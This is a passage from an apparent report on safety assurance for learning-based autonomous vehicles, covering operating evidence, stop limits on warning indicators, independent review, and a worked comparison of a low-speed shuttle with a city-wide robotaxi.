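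One proposal is to use operating data to check individual claims in the safety case as well as the overall crash record. For example, if the system starts taking longer to detect objects at dusk, the operator can lower its confidence in the claim about dusk before anyone is hurt.

Operating evidence alone would allow only very slow growth. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company with 10,000 failure-free hours and no other evidence could add only about 100 hours if it wanted a 99% chance of completing them without a dangerous failure. The chance of getting from 10,000 to 20,000 hours without one is 50%, whether the company does it in one step or a hundred. Small steps still help because fewer vehicles are on the road when the first failure occurs, so the company has a better chance of stopping the service before the second.

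For a safety argument to replace a numerical target, the operator must commit to stopping. The seminar participants proposed safety performance indicators, which are measurable warning signs linked to the claims in the safety case. If the operator and the regulator agree on limits for these indicators in advance, they know when to withdraw approval, even though the argument itself sets no numerical failure rate.

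Suppose a fleet normally has two dangerously late detections per 1,000 hours. The table shows how often it would reach each of two possible limits in 1,000 hours.

| The operator stops at | Unnecessary stop, rate unchanged | Stop if the rate has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 late detections | 1.7% | 81% |
| 8 late detections | 0.1% | 55% |

If the fleet drives 1,000 hours a day, a limit of six means an unnecessary stop about every two months. An operator may find this too expensive and ask to raise the limit, so the regulator should have to approve any change. Warning signs also can't reveal a harmless miss that no sensor recorded.

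Finally, an independent reviewer should be able to refuse approval, because outside reviewers have less reason to favour the system than its developers do. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases for AI before it is deployed in critical contexts. Habli and colleagues cite a scheme from a British defence standard that requires more evidence and more independence for newer problems and solutions.

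But independent review is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. Reviewers also need enough time and access to the data, but companies tend to treat training data as a competitive advantage, according to Troubitsyna and colleagues. Even good reviewers will miss some flaws, and they can confidently reject an argument only if they know what justifies rejecting it.

### A slow shuttle and a city-wide robotaxi

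In an illustrative example, a shuttle travels at 10 km/h on a fixed three-kilometre route, and a driverless robotaxi travels at up to 50 km/h throughout a city. Neither has a service record yet.

| Condition | Shuttle | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Mostly met: a crash involves a twenty-fifth of the energy per kilogram | Not met |
| Independent barrier | A simple sensor can stop the shuttle for anything within three metres | The car must decide what to brake for more than 20 metres ahead |
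| Gradual growth | One shuttle collects 3,650 hours a year at ten hours a day | 1,000 cars collect 8.8 million hours a year running day and night |
| Warning signs | The barrier reveals many of the network's misses | There are far more data, but misses shared by all sensors stay hidden |
| Independent review | Reviewers can walk the whole route | Reviewers can inspect only samples |

Suppose the shuttle's network misses a dangerous obstacle once in 100 hours, the barrier then fails in one of 10,000 cases, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a serious injury. The rate of serious injuries is

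0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The developers could support the first two figures with a realistic amount of testing. In 1,000 hours of driving with an attendant, they would see the network miss about ten times. For the barrier, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 500 hours on a test track at one trial a minute. They would have to use accident data to estimate the risk of serious injury.

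They would also have to argue that the two systems fail independently. If 1% of the obstacles that the network misses are ones the barrier can't detect either, such as a child lying below the sensor's beam, the injury rate rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A second sensor near the ground or a bumper that stops the shuttle on contact could reduce this risk. With such protection, a reviewer could reasonably accept the shuttle without a demonstrated rate for the whole vehicle. The safety case would still contain numbers, mostly for a simple barrier that engineers can test thoroughly.

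The robotaxi can't rely on a barrier in the same way. If a simple guard made it brake for every plastic bag, the cars behind might hit it, and a guard that could tell which objects matter would itself depend on learned perception. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian the system fails to detect may die before any other protection takes effect, so the open defeaters about rare and unknown situations remain serious. A reviewer should not approve a driverless city-wide launch based on a safety argument alone.

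The company could instead start with safety drivers, low speeds and a few districts, and expand as evidence accumulates. A fleet of 1,000 cars that ran for a year without a dangerous failure would support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, provided the software didn't change. A single shuttle running for a year would support a rate no lower than about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The case for the robotaxi is weaker at launch, but its fleet can eventually provide much stronger statistical evidence.
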